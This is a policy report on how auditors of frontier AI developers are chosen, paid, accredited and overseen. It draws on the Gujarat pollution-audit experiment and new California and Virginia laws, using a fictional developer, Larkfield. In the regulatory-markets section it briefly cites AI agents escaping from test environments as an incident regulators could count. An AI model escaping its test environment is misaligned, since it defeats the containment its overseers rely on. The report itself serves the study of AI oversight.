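By default, a developer would choose and pay its own auditor. The White House accord and the Illinois act both leave the hiring to the developer. Other industries work the same way. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the audited firm hired its auditor directly in every audit market they knew of. Their experiment in India shows that this arrangement can fail badly and that a regulator can improve it. But a developer can influence even auditors it does not pay, because it controls access to its models and can offer jobs to the auditors' staff.

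### How a client can influence its auditor

A contract that paid the auditor only for a clean report would create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues reject such terms but warn that banning them is not enough, because an auditor may still think that future work depends on favourable findings.

Suppose the auditor of the fictional Larkfield finds that staff tested an outdated version of one model. The auditor has to decide whether this deviation is material, and could easily defend calling it minor. Even if Larkfield's managers make no threats, the auditor knows that the managers will decide in the spring whether to renew the contract. The auditor may not notice this pressure. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

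Side contracts make the problem worse. If Larkfield pays a firm $500,000 for the audit and $3 million for model evaluations, the firm risks losing $3.5 million by writing a harsh report. The firm may also have to judge its own work, as in Desai's example of an evaluator that helped design the controls it now reviews. An evaluator that had sold Larkfield its biology quiz would have little reason to point out that the quiz was too easy.

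A developer can also shop for a lenient auditor before it signs a contract. Larkfield could ask three firms how they would treat a late signature and hire the most lenient one. The stricter firms would lose the work before they had criticized anything, and they might be less strict the next time a developer asked.

Some evidence of this kind of bias comes from credit ratings, where the company that issues a bond usually pays for its rating. Duflo and colleagues describe a study by Strobl and Xia, who compared the ratings that two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors, gave to the same companies. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

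### A market with very few clients

An auditor with hundreds of clients can afford to lose one. But suppose Larkfield's auditor has only five clients, each paying $2 million a year, and annual costs of $9 million. Losing Larkfield would cut the auditor's income by a fifth and turn a $1 million profit into a $1 million loss, unless it laid off staff.

According to Brundage and colleagues, other professions typically treat a client as a possible threat to a firm's independence if it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. If all clients paid equal fees, a firm would need at least ten to keep each one's share to 10%, and at least seven to keep it below 15%. A firm whose only work was auditing all six signatories of the White House accord would get about 17% of its income from each, which exceeds both limits.

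Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could also serve less advanced AI companies. A Big Four accounting firm would easily stay under the limit, since one developer's fee would be a tiny share of its income. But the partner in charge of the audit might still depend heavily on that client.

Having few clients makes it harder for auditors to stay independent, but the shortage of auditors partly offsets this. If only three firms can do the work and all three are busy, Larkfield can't easily replace one that annoys it. This protection would weaken as more firms entered the market.

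### The Gujarat experiment

The best causal evidence on auditor independence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants must hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and sends the results to the state regulator. Before the experiment, regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements they reported.

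Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years. They assigned about half the plants to it at random and left the rest under the old rules. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
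- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To measure how honest the reports were, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some of the plants under the old rules. The auditors at those plants reported that 93% were within the legal limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, but the repeat readings showed that 59% were above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good.

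Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants they audited under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

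About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports a 28% reduction across air and water pollutants, but the paper found a statistically significant fall only in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties because the regulator reserved those for extreme violations.

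The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant under the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat readings, for example, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the numbers.

In 2015, Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor and the plant pays a fixed price, so neither the plant nor the regulator has any say in the choice.

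### What carries over to AI

The main lesson for AI is that the same auditor can be more or less honest depending on who chooses and pays it. Larkfield could hire a firm with an excellent record and still get a report that is too lenient. Gujarat's later reform suggests that the audited company can keep paying, as long as it does not choose the auditor or negotiate the price.

Repeat checks would suit much of a compliance audit. Suppose Larkfield's auditor checks 40 commitments and wrongly passes three. A second auditor repeats eight of the checks, chosen at random. The chance that the second auditor picks at least one of the three is

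1 − (32 × 31 × 30) / (40 × 39 × 38) ≈ 0.50

An auditor with a 50% chance of being caught would probably be more careful. But a second auditor can repeat a comparison of two logs much more reliably than a judgement about whether evidence was "strong". Two honest auditors could disagree about the evidence, so it would be hard to tie pay to accuracy.

Random assignment would be harder too. The Gujarat researchers could choose from dozens of certified audit firms that did fairly standard work. An AI regulator might have only three qualified firms to choose from, one of which had sold the developer its safety tests. An independent body could exclude firms with such conflicts and then choose the auditor, though this would give the body considerable power. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when getting to know the client takes a lot of work, as it would at a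 frontier developer.

The gains might also be smaller in AI. Auditors in Gujarat were inventing readings in a market where the usual fee did not cover the cost of the work, and nothing comparable has come to light among the organisations that evaluate frontier models. A developer that expects no penalty for a bad report also has less reason to change its conduct than a factory that could have its electricity cut off.

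### What would an audit cost?

No one seems to have published an estimate of what a compliance audit of a frontier developer would cost. Homewood and colleagues list the main expenses without putting figures on them. Reviewers' fees usually rise with the hours they work. Staff have to give interviews, lawyers have to check what the company discloses, and senior managers have to negotiate the terms. Some of these costs are the same however narrow the review is, so they burden small companies most. A company can save money by appointing one person to coordinate the review and by involving its lawyers early.

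The budget of AVERI, Brundage's institute, allows a very rough estimate of what an audit would cost. According to Kahn, AVERI wanted $13 million to cover 14 staff for two years, which is about $464,000 per person per year, or $8,900 a week. At that rate, an audit that took six people eight weeks would cost about $430,000. This is less than 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million, the level above which Illinois requires audits. If the same six people spent two weeks reviewing each of Larkfield's twelve releases, the reviews would cost about $1.3 million a year.

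A commercial audit firm might charge several times as much. Even at five times AVERI's rate, the annual audit would cost only about 0.4% of that company's revenue. Fees alone are therefore unlikely to be a serious obstacle for the largest developers, though staff time and delayed releases could well cost them more.

Readers of an audit report should worry more about a very low price than a high one. In Gujarat, the low going rate was evidence that auditors were skipping measurements. If a firm offered to audit Larkfield's whole framework for $20,000, the fee would cover little more than two weeks of one person's time at AVERI's rate.

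### Who else could pay?

Brundage and colleagues report that philanthropy and developers' own payments fund most AI assessment today. They list several alternatives, including levies, insurers and business customers, but don't recommend any yet because there is so little evidence on how well they work. They wanted to see progress towards new payment models by the end of 2026. The accord sets the same deadline for six companies to hire auditors under the existing payment model.

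**A levy or pooled fund.** Developers would pay into a fund without choosing who received the money. If six developers with revenue of $10 billion each paid 0.1%, the fund would collect $60 million a year, enough for about 130 people at AVERI's cost per head. If an industry body ran the fund, the largest contributors would probably gain influence over it and might steer work away from critical auditors. If a regulator ran it, officials would decide who got the work, and politicians might press them to go easy on a favoured company.

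**Insurers.** An insurer that covers a developer loses money if an auditor misses a danger, so it has reason to want accurate findings. Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention for this reason. But an insurer cares mainly about losses it would have to cover. If Larkfield's policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer loses the same amount whether an accident causes $1 billion of damage or $100 billion. Auditors paid by insurers might therefore focus on common, moderate losses, while safety frameworks mostly concern catastrophes.

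**Investors and business customers.** Investors considering putting billions into a developer want to know about hidden risks, and Brundage told Kahn that it would make sense for them to demand audits. Once they have invested, bad news lowers the value of their shares, so they may prefer to hear it in private. Business customers want to know whether a model is safe for their own purposes, which may have little to do with biological weapons. Each customer would also prefer that another customer pay for the audit.

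**Public money.** Taxpayers already fund much model evaluation. According to Brundage and colleagues, Britain's AI Security Institute reports £66 million in annual funding and more than 100 technical staff. With public funding, auditors would not depend on their clients for money, but ministers and legislators could cut the budget or change its priorities. A government that sees its AI developers as a national asset may also not welcome a damaging report.

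**Philanthropy.** Donors have paid for much of the existing expertise. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced roughly $38 million for a joint project with the research organisation RAND, including about $17 million for METR. FAR.AI, which also works on AI safety, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Evaluators with this kind of money can offend a developer without putting their funding at risk. But donors decide which evaluators survive and which risks they study, and they can lose interest much faster than a legislature can repeal a levy.

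### AVERI's donors

AVERI shows how hard it is to find money with no interest attached. By January 2026, it had raised $7.5 million of its $13 million goal, or about 14 months of planned spending. Kahn names these funders:

- the organisations Halcyon Futures, Fathom, Coefficient Giving, the Good Forever Foundation and Sympatico Ventures
- the insurer AI Underwriting Company (AIUC)
- two individuals, Craig Falls and Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator.

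AVERI also received donations from current and former employees of frontier developers, though not from executives. Brundage described them as people who "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. Some of these donors may own shares in the companies that AVERI wants audited.

TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026), an interview summary, reports that AVERI takes no cash from frontier developers but accepts credits for using their models. These credits are worth money, and a developer could stop providing them.

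AIUC has a clearer interest, since it could sell more insurance and certification if audits became common. Brundage said AIUC valued auditing as a check on compliance with standards that it was writing. Two of its employees helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, which singles out payment by insurers as promising. The argument for insurers may still be right, and there is no sign that the donation shaped it. But readers should know about the connection, as they would want to know about an auditor's other contracts.

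AVERI does not sell audits, so its donors cannot pay it for a favorable verdict. They could have more influence over the standards it helps write, such as which risks an audit must cover. Coefficient Giving funds both AVERI and FAR.AI, so its views could affect several parts of this small field.

### Influence that needs no fee

An evaluator that works for free still needs the developer to give it access. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that could lose them access to future models. The outsiders who investigated OpenAI's agents took no fee, yet they acknowledged that concern about future invitations had affected some of their editing. Changing who pays would not remove this pressure. If a levy funded METR's whole budget, for example, Anthropic could still decline to renew METR's access.

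Jobs are another source of influence. An auditor who hopes to work at Larkfield next year may not want to embarrass its head of safety, and one who used to work there may be too ready to trust old friends. People in this field change jobs often. Brundage came from OpenAI. According to the author notes in *Trust but Verify*, the report on California's frontier AI law, one contributor has joined Anthropic since working on the report, another OpenAI, a third California's Office of Emergency Services, and two more Coefficient Giving. The contributor who went to OpenAI, Dean Ball, is also a co-author of *Frontier AI Auditing*.

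None of this shows that anyone softened their conclusions. People who have worked at a developer often know where to look for problems, and a government office needs staff who understand the technology. Still, the people who write the rules, fund the auditors and run the safety teams have often worked together.

Many experts own shares in frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs. But former employees of a private company may be unable to sell their shares quickly, and an auditor with an ordinary index fund may indirectly own a small part of a developer.

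An outlook that an auditor shares with a developer is harder to detect than a shareholding or a job offer. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. People in such a small field tend to read the same papers and worry about the same risks. An auditor who regards Larkfield as the responsible developer in a dangerous race may hesitate to publish findings that would help its rivals. Shared assumptions can also make auditors too harsh, for instance on a company that disagrees with them about which risks matter. Adding accountants or security specialists to the team would help, since they are less likely to share those assumptions.

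### Terms that could protect auditors

**Disclosure** is the easiest remedy. Desai wants assessors to reveal relevant commercial relationships before they start work. The AEF-1 standard already requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Larkfield's auditor could publish the share of its income that comes from Larkfield and list any staff who used to work there. Readers could then give the report less weight, though they would have to guess how much less.

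**Limits on other services** remove some conflicts of interest instead of just revealing them. US law restricts what else accounting firms can sell to companies they audit. A similar rule in AI would stop Larkfield's evaluator from auditing its own test. It would also shrink the pool of auditors, because the organisations that know most about frontier models often already work for the developers.

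**Cooling-off periods** make people wait before they move between an auditor and a company it audits. Brundage and colleagues want them to apply in both directions, but recognise that a long wait could exclude too many experts. They suggest that a recent employee of a developer could do a narrow technical task for the audit team without leading it. The former employee might then lead the audit in practice while someone else holds the title. Requiring lead auditors to sign their findings would make this harder, and some evidence from financial auditing suggests that signatures improve results.

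**Rotation** forces a company to change its auditor every few years. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission backed mandatory rotation for financial auditors, but Congress did not adopt it in its 2002 reforms. Gujarat limited auditors to three consecutive years at one plant. It also made them renew their certification every two years and could ban those who filed false reports. Auditors still falsified 29% of readings, which suggests that rotation achieves little when each new client also chooses its own auditor. An auditor that leaves Larkfield after three years still has to persuade the next developer to hire it.

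**Standard contracts** would make it harder for developers to shop for favourable terms. If every audit gave the auditor the same minimum access and right to publish, Larkfield could not pick a firm for accepting less. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements for testing models before release, and the AI Evaluator Forum recommends a baseline for such contracts. A standard contract could also require payment in advance. New York's attorney general secured a similar term from credit rating agencies in 2008, so that agencies would be paid whatever rating they gave.

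A contract could also fix the auditor's term at three years and prevent Larkfield from ending it early without publishing a reason. This would protect the auditor from dismissal over one unfavorable report, but in the third year it would again have a reason to please Larkfield unless the contract also ruled out renewal. Larkfield would also be stuck with an auditor that proved incompetent, so someone independent would need the power to remove it.

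### Does reputation already keep auditors honest?

One argument holds that elaborate payment schemes are unnecessary because an auditor that approves a dishonest company risks the reputation its business depends on, so careless auditors will lose clients. METR's conduct gives this argument some support. In May 2026 it publicly criticised one of Anthropic's risk reports, although it relied on the company for access. METR is funded largely by donations, so a reputation for candour is very valuable to it.

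Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. They also expect reputation to work better in markets with only a few large auditors, and AI auditing may well become such a market. But they point out that even in very concentrated markets in the United States, reports did not stay reliable without regulatory oversight.

An auditor can also profit from a reputation for leniency. Readers want an accurate auditor, but the company being audited usually does the hiring, and a company with something to hide wants a lenient one. A lenient auditor suffers only if its mistakes are discovered. Bond investors eventually learn that a credit rating was too generous when the borrower fails to pay. But if Larkfield's auditor overlooks an untested model and the model happens to cause no harm, the mistake may never damage the auditor's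 reputation.

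## Who would oversee the auditors, and should states license them?

No public body yet appears to inspect the work of the firms that audit frontier AI developers. If an auditor passed the fictional company Larkfield without ever opening its test log, nobody would check the audit, and the auditor could move on to another developer the next month.

Desai, whose firm Schellman sells such assessments, sees a gap of this kind in the White House accord. The accord does not specify what qualifications assessors need or how they should handle conflicts of interest. She warns that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors and independent reviews of their work.

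### Accreditation and inspection

Brundage and colleagues would screen auditors before they start work, through accreditation, and check their work afterwards, through an "auditor of auditors".

To earn basic accreditation, an auditor would have to understand AI systems, audit methods and professional ethics. Auditors could then add endorsements in specialities such as biosecurity, information security or capability evaluation. A firm could also be accredited if it had enough accredited staff and sound quality controls. People without accreditation could still do limited tasks, such as technical analysis. At Larkfield, an auditor with basic accreditation might compare the test log with the release log, while someone with a biosecurity endorsement judged the biology quiz.

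The accrediting body would need the power to set the requirements, test applicants and withdraw certificates. Developers would also need a reason to choose certified auditors, since otherwise Larkfield could hire a firm without a certificate. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments could require accredited auditors when they buy AI services for health or defence. They also suggest training academic researchers as auditors, so that the requirement does not shrink an already small pool.

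A certificate shows what auditors know, but not how carefully they work. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books, had many qualified accountants. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites the firm's collapse as proof that one fraud can destroy an auditor, but Enron's investors had lost their money before the firm collapsed. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that inspects the auditors of listed companies.

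Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. It would write standards for auditors, with final approval from the government, and check whether auditors met them. It could revoke accreditation, fine auditors and refer serious cases for enforcement. As a private body, it could pay more than the government does, which would help it hire people who could otherwise work for a frontier developer.

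One way to inspect an audit is to have a second auditor repeat it with the same access. The second auditor would need Larkfield's logs and staff as well as the first auditor's notes. Larkfield might refuse, so a law or a clause in every audit contract would have to require it to grant access. Each inspection would also expose the company's secrets to more people.

Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. The raw figure can flatter them. Suppose two auditors each examine Larkfield's 40 commitments and fail four, but only one failure appears on both lists. They agree on 34 of the 40, or 85%. But two auditors who each failed four commitments at random would agree on about

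(0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 82%

so the real auditors did barely better than chance. An inspector should look mainly at whether they found the same failures.

The overseer could fall under the influence of the industry or of one government. Brundage and colleagues would therefore fill much of its board with people from outside both AI and auditing, and let several governments appoint and remove members. Political influence is a practical worry because the choice of evaluators is already contentious. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has supported much work on AI safety. A politically appointed board could deny such evaluators accreditation because of those ties, or ignore real conflicts of interest because it liked their views.

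Auditors may also need protection from the companies they examine. A developer whose share price fell after a critical report might sue the auditor, and a small audit firm could decline the riskiest clients to avoid being sued. Brundage and colleagues support a narrow legal shield for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice. They warn against a shield so broad that neither the developer nor the auditor is liable when something goes wrong.

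Creating an oversight body with these powers would take time because it requires legislation. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, donors, investors and insurers to pay for public assessments of audit quality.

### A market in private regulators

An accredited auditor still checks a company against rules that someone else wrote. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would let private bodies write the rules too. In their regulatory market, which they described in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), governments and companies would take these steps:

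1. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, but not the methods for reaching them.
2. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that their methods would achieve those outcomes.
3. Every AI developer covered by the system must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but may choose which.
4. The private regulator sets detailed requirements for its clients and checks that they comply.
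5. The government measures the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator that falls short.

In Larkfield's case, the government might limit how much a model may help a novice make a pathogen. One private regulator might require a laboratory trial before each release, and another might require strong filters and constant monitoring. Larkfield would choose one of these regulators and pay for its services.

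Private regulation is attractive because a private regulator could change a rule about testing in a week, while a legislature may take years. Competition also gives private regulators a reason to find cheaper ways of reaching the same level of safety, and they can pay enough to attract experts. Brundage and colleagues mention this kind of proposal in their discussion of possible audit laws, but do not recommend it.

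The proposal depends on outcomes that a government can measure, and the outcomes that matter most in safety frameworks are rare. Suppose the government wants each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe to stay at or below 0.1% a year. One private regulator achieves this for its six clients. A careless competitor, also with six clients, lets each of them run a risk of 1% a year. If the risks are independent, the chances of ten years without a catastrophe are

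careful regulator: 0.999⁶⁰ ≈ 0.94

careless regulator: 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55

A careless regulator would more likely than not have a perfect record after a decade, so the government would have no obvious reason to withdraw its licence.

The government could count more frequent events instead, such as thefts of data or AI agents that escape from test environments. But private regulators would then have a reason not to look hard for incidents at their clients. The government could also run its own tests of the clients' models, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. A regulatory market looks more workable for common harms, such as chatbots giving children dangerous advice, because the government would have thousands of cases to count.

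The market also needs enough regulators for them to compete with one another. If three regulators shared the accord's six signatories equally, each would have two clients. Withdrawing one licence would leave the other two with 50% more work each, and officials might well tolerate a poor regulator to avoid that. There is hardly a market to license yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on one plan for federal regulation, lists a certified assessor ecosystem among the things that do not yet exist and would take several years to build.

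Finally, officials have to be able to judge the private regulators. This takes less work than regulating every developer directly, since a small expert team could repeat a sample of the checks, but it is not cheap. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports a state estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an early version of a programme that would mainly have enrolled AI auditors and received complaints about them. Judging whether the auditors' methods kept risk low would need more expensive staff.

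### Would verifiers compete to be lenient?

Developers that choose their own verifier may choose the least demanding one, and the threat of losing a licence may not prevent this. Suppose a verifier can win another client worth $2 million a year in profit by ignoring late signatures and outdated tests, and that losing its licence would cost it $20 million in future profit. Leniency is then profitable unless the chance of losing the licence is above 10% a year, and the chance will be well below that if the licensing agency rarely inspects verifiers.

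The pollution audits in Gujarat suggest that licensing alone achieves little, since false reports were common even though the state certified its auditors. A state that licenses AI verifiers would probably also need some of the measures from the Gujarat experiment, especially the unannounced repeat checks. It could also publish how often each verifier passes its clients, although a high pass rate might just mean that those clients are careful developers.

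Verifiers face more pressure to be lenient if their certificates also protect developers in court. Suppose Larkfield has a 1% chance each year of having to pay $1 billion in damages, an expected cost of $10 million a year. A certificate that halved this cost would be worth $5 million a year to Larkfield, whether or not it became any safer, so Larkfield would prefer a verifier that asked few questions.

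### Legal protection in exchange for verification

Fathom, a non-profit that also helps fund Brundage's institute, has promoted a voluntary version of private verification in several states. According to Axios' *Bill spotlight*, a company would ask an independent verification organisation (IVO) to certify that it met a heightened standard of care in a particular area, such as children's safety. In return, the company would get some protection from lawsuits. Hadfield and Clark would instead require developers to take part.

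The reward is reasonable because developers have little reason to volunteer for a demanding check if they gain nothing from it, and courts have few settled standards for deciding whether an AI company was careful enough. Andrew Freedman, a co-founder of Fathom, told Axios that certified systems would carry less risk than the industry standard, though not zero risk. If he is right, the reward would lead to safer systems for the public and make the law more predictable for developers.

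A liability shield would make it harder for people harmed by a certified system to win compensation. Brundage and colleagues warn against giving companies "something for nothing", meaning a broad shield in exchange for a shallow audit by unqualified auditors. They think the case for a shield is strongest when a user knowingly misuses a model in a way the developer could not plausibly have prevented, even with best practice. Larkfield's untested release would not qualify, since the company could easily have tested it.

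California's SB 813, which stalled in 2025, began as a bill of this kind. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes a version in which private bodies would certify AI systems, and a legal presumption might protect the developer of a certified model in a civil lawsuit. If Larkfield had that protection, an injured person suing it would have to overcome the presumption.

### What California and Virginia enacted

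By the time California and Virginia passed laws on IVOs in 2026, legislators had removed most of the original model.

| Measure | Earlier version | What became law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 813 | Private bodies certify AI systems, and a certificate can protect the developer in court | A state agency designates expert auditors as IVOs; no developer has to use one, and an audit does not decide a lawsuit |
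| California AB 1405 | Auditors enrol with the state and may not take a job with a client for 12 months after the audit | Auditors must register from 2029; they may not seek or accept a job with the client during the audit |
| Virginia HB 797 | A state agency licenses IVOs | A legislative commission studies whether to create a framework for IVOs |

SB 813 changed several times. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the source of a January version that would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety. MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026) reported that in June the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member behind AB 1405, agreed to make their bills work together. Both bills became law on 9 September.

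GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which does not create a commission. By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) and develop procedures for suspending or removing them. Possible grounds include conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity. An IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The agency must also convene working groups on standards, whose members include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

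Very little of the legal protection remains. If someone sues Larkfield over harm from its model, the fact that Larkfield was audited under one of the agency's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Larkfield's lawyers could cite the audit as evidence of care, and the injured person's lawyers could reply that the auditor never looked at the release in question. Since a certificate no longer provides a presumption, developers have less reason to look for an easy one, but also less reason to use an IVO at all.

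AB 1405 comes closer to a licence. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering, according to the summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors may not take on a client if a relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. The law exempts registered accountants who meet certain conditions from some requirements, because the state already regulates them.

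SB 813 defines a covered AI audit as one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether Larkfield followed the framework it must publish under SB 53 would probably count. A voluntary audit under the White House accord might not, so Larkfield could perhaps still hire an unregistered firm for that.

The Transparency Coalition says the two laws set up standards and "a state licensing process for IVOs". That overstates what California has done. Auditors must register, but registration mainly requires them to supply information and follow rules of conduct. An auditor must prove its expertise to be designated an IVO, but it can work without that designation. Neither law appears to require the agency to inspect audits routinely or repeat any of them, as the AI version of the PCAOB would. The agency would probably learn of a careless audit only if someone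 complained, and Larkfield would be unlikely to complain about an auditor that passed it.

Virginia was more cautious. The bill as introduced would have had the state's information technology agency license IVOs (VPAP, *HB797*, 2026), but legislators replaced this with a study, and the governor signed the amended bill in April. Fathom (2026) reported votes of 84 to 14 and 40 to 0 and called Virginia the first state to advance the IVO model through legislation. The enacted text contains no licence and no legal protection (Virginia General Assembly, *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts*, 2026). It directs a commission of legislators to consider, among other things, whether anyone can measure the risks well enough, and to examine licensing only if it first recommends a framework for IVOs. The commission's report was due by 1 November 2026. The budget for this work was $25,000 (Virginia General Assembly,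 *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations*, 2026), which would pay for roughly three weeks of one person's time at AVERI's cost per head.

The accord's signatories are due to hire auditors by the end of 2026, a year before California must publish its criteria for IVOs and two years before registration becomes mandatory. Illinois's mandatory audits begin in 2028. The first auditors will therefore establish many of the practices that the California agency later has to judge.

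### Federal examiners inside the companies

Some people would rather have the government do the checking itself. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy document from November, proposes placing teams of federal examiners inside companies developing the most advanced models. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models and would review safeguards during development. The document compares them to the federal examiners of large banks and nuclear plants, and to the Pentagon staff who work in weapons factories.

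These examiners would check a company against federal requirements rather than its own framework. Federal agencies would publish a scale of AI hazards within six months, with required safeguards at each level, much as the government already classifies nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle pathogens. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Examiners would deal only with national security, not business decisions or content moderation. Six months is very short, given that experts still disagree about how to measure some of these dangers.

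Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario* describes how such a system would work at a fictional company, Unicorn AI. Ten to twelve examiners have a standing assignment at the company. They read internal test results and records of who raised which concerns, but do not approve research or attend product decisions. After two years, they know which tests the company takes seriously, and would ask why a test that used to take six weeks now takes two. A separate federal team tests each new model before the company uses it internally. When that team finds that a model has crossed a cyber threshold in Unicorn's framework, the lead examiner sends a findings letter, and the company has seven days to respond. Unicorn then stops using the model internally, because its framework requires it to.

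In the last step, a government official does the compliance check instead of a hired auditor. This has clear advantages, because Unicorn did not choose the examiners and cannot dismiss them, and they can act before a release. At Larkfield, a resident examiner could have noticed the outdated test in the two weeks before the model was released, while a yearly auditor might have found it months later.

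Examiners would be hard to recruit. Unicorn is the twelfth company in the imagined system, and twelve teams of 10 to 12 examiners would require 120 to 144 people. That is a large share of the few hundred people who were evaluating the safety of frontier AI full-time in early 2026, many of whom earn far more than a civil servant.

Resident examiners can also become too comfortable with the company, or see a problem and fail to act. The Federal Reserve has acknowledged that its supervisors spotted weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed in 2023 but did not make the bank fix them quickly enough. Examiners answer to an administration, which could leave posts empty or tell them to go easy on a favoured company. An auditor under contract has different loyalties, which offers some protection against this.

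Outsiders may also learn little from government examination. In the Unicorn story, the dispute over the cyber threshold never becomes public. Customers and rival developers would have to trust that the examiners were doing their job. The Illinois act, by contrast, requires developers to publish their audit results.

Governments could use examiners and auditors together. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. They also asked Congress to let states add their own rules. With both examiners and auditors in place, examiners could watch Larkfield's releases as they happened and repeat some of the auditor's checks, while the auditor published a yearly conclusion. The examiners would then do part of the work that Brundage and colleagues want from an auditor of auditors.

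## What should happen when an audit finds a breach?

An auditor can report a breach but cannot make the developer fix it. What happens next depends largely on how often audits take place, who reads the findings, and whether a breach delays the developer's next releases. Homewood and colleagues set out options for each, and a developer would do best to choose among them before it knows the auditor's findings.

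### How long a breach can go unnoticed

Suppose an auditor visits the fictional developer Larkfield once a year, and a breach is equally likely in any month. The average breach would be six months old when the audit begins. Two audits a year would cut that to three months. A check before each release would be more burdensome, but it would catch a missed test before any customer used the model.

A company could also order audits whenever it likes, as Homewood and colleagues suggest for a minimal arrangement. This lets a company schedule its first audit for a quiet month. But the company can also wait until its records look good, and outsiders can't be sure there will be a second audit.

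If audits happen only after set events, such as a release or a serious incident, problems can build up unseen when those events are far apart. A yearly audit combined with a short check of the required tests before each release would cover both the releases and the time between them.

Someone also has to check the fix. If Larkfield promises in November to fix its release procedure, the next annual auditor won't check whether it did until a year later. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the developer issue a follow-up report on how it will deal with worrying findings. The audit contract could also bring the auditor back after, say, 60 days.

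### Who reads the report

A developer could keep the whole audit secret. Managers and staff may then speak more freely, but outsiders gain no confidence in the company.

Larkfield could instead announce only that an audit took place. Nuclear plants can do this after reviews by the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose results are confidential. Technology companies advertise security certifications but show the underlying reports only to people who sign a non-disclosure agreement. But a certification is better evidence of compliance than a bare announcement, because a company has to meet a standard to be certified, whereas Larkfield could truthfully announce an audit that it had failed.

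A published summary is more useful, but whoever writes it can leave out the worst finding. Homewood and colleagues suggest that the auditor write it. Brundage and colleagues would let the company publish its own summary if the auditor attests that it is fair. Publishing a detailed report that includes the planned fixes gives the company a stronger reason to make them. However, readers may suspect the company of using redactions to hide embarrassing findings.

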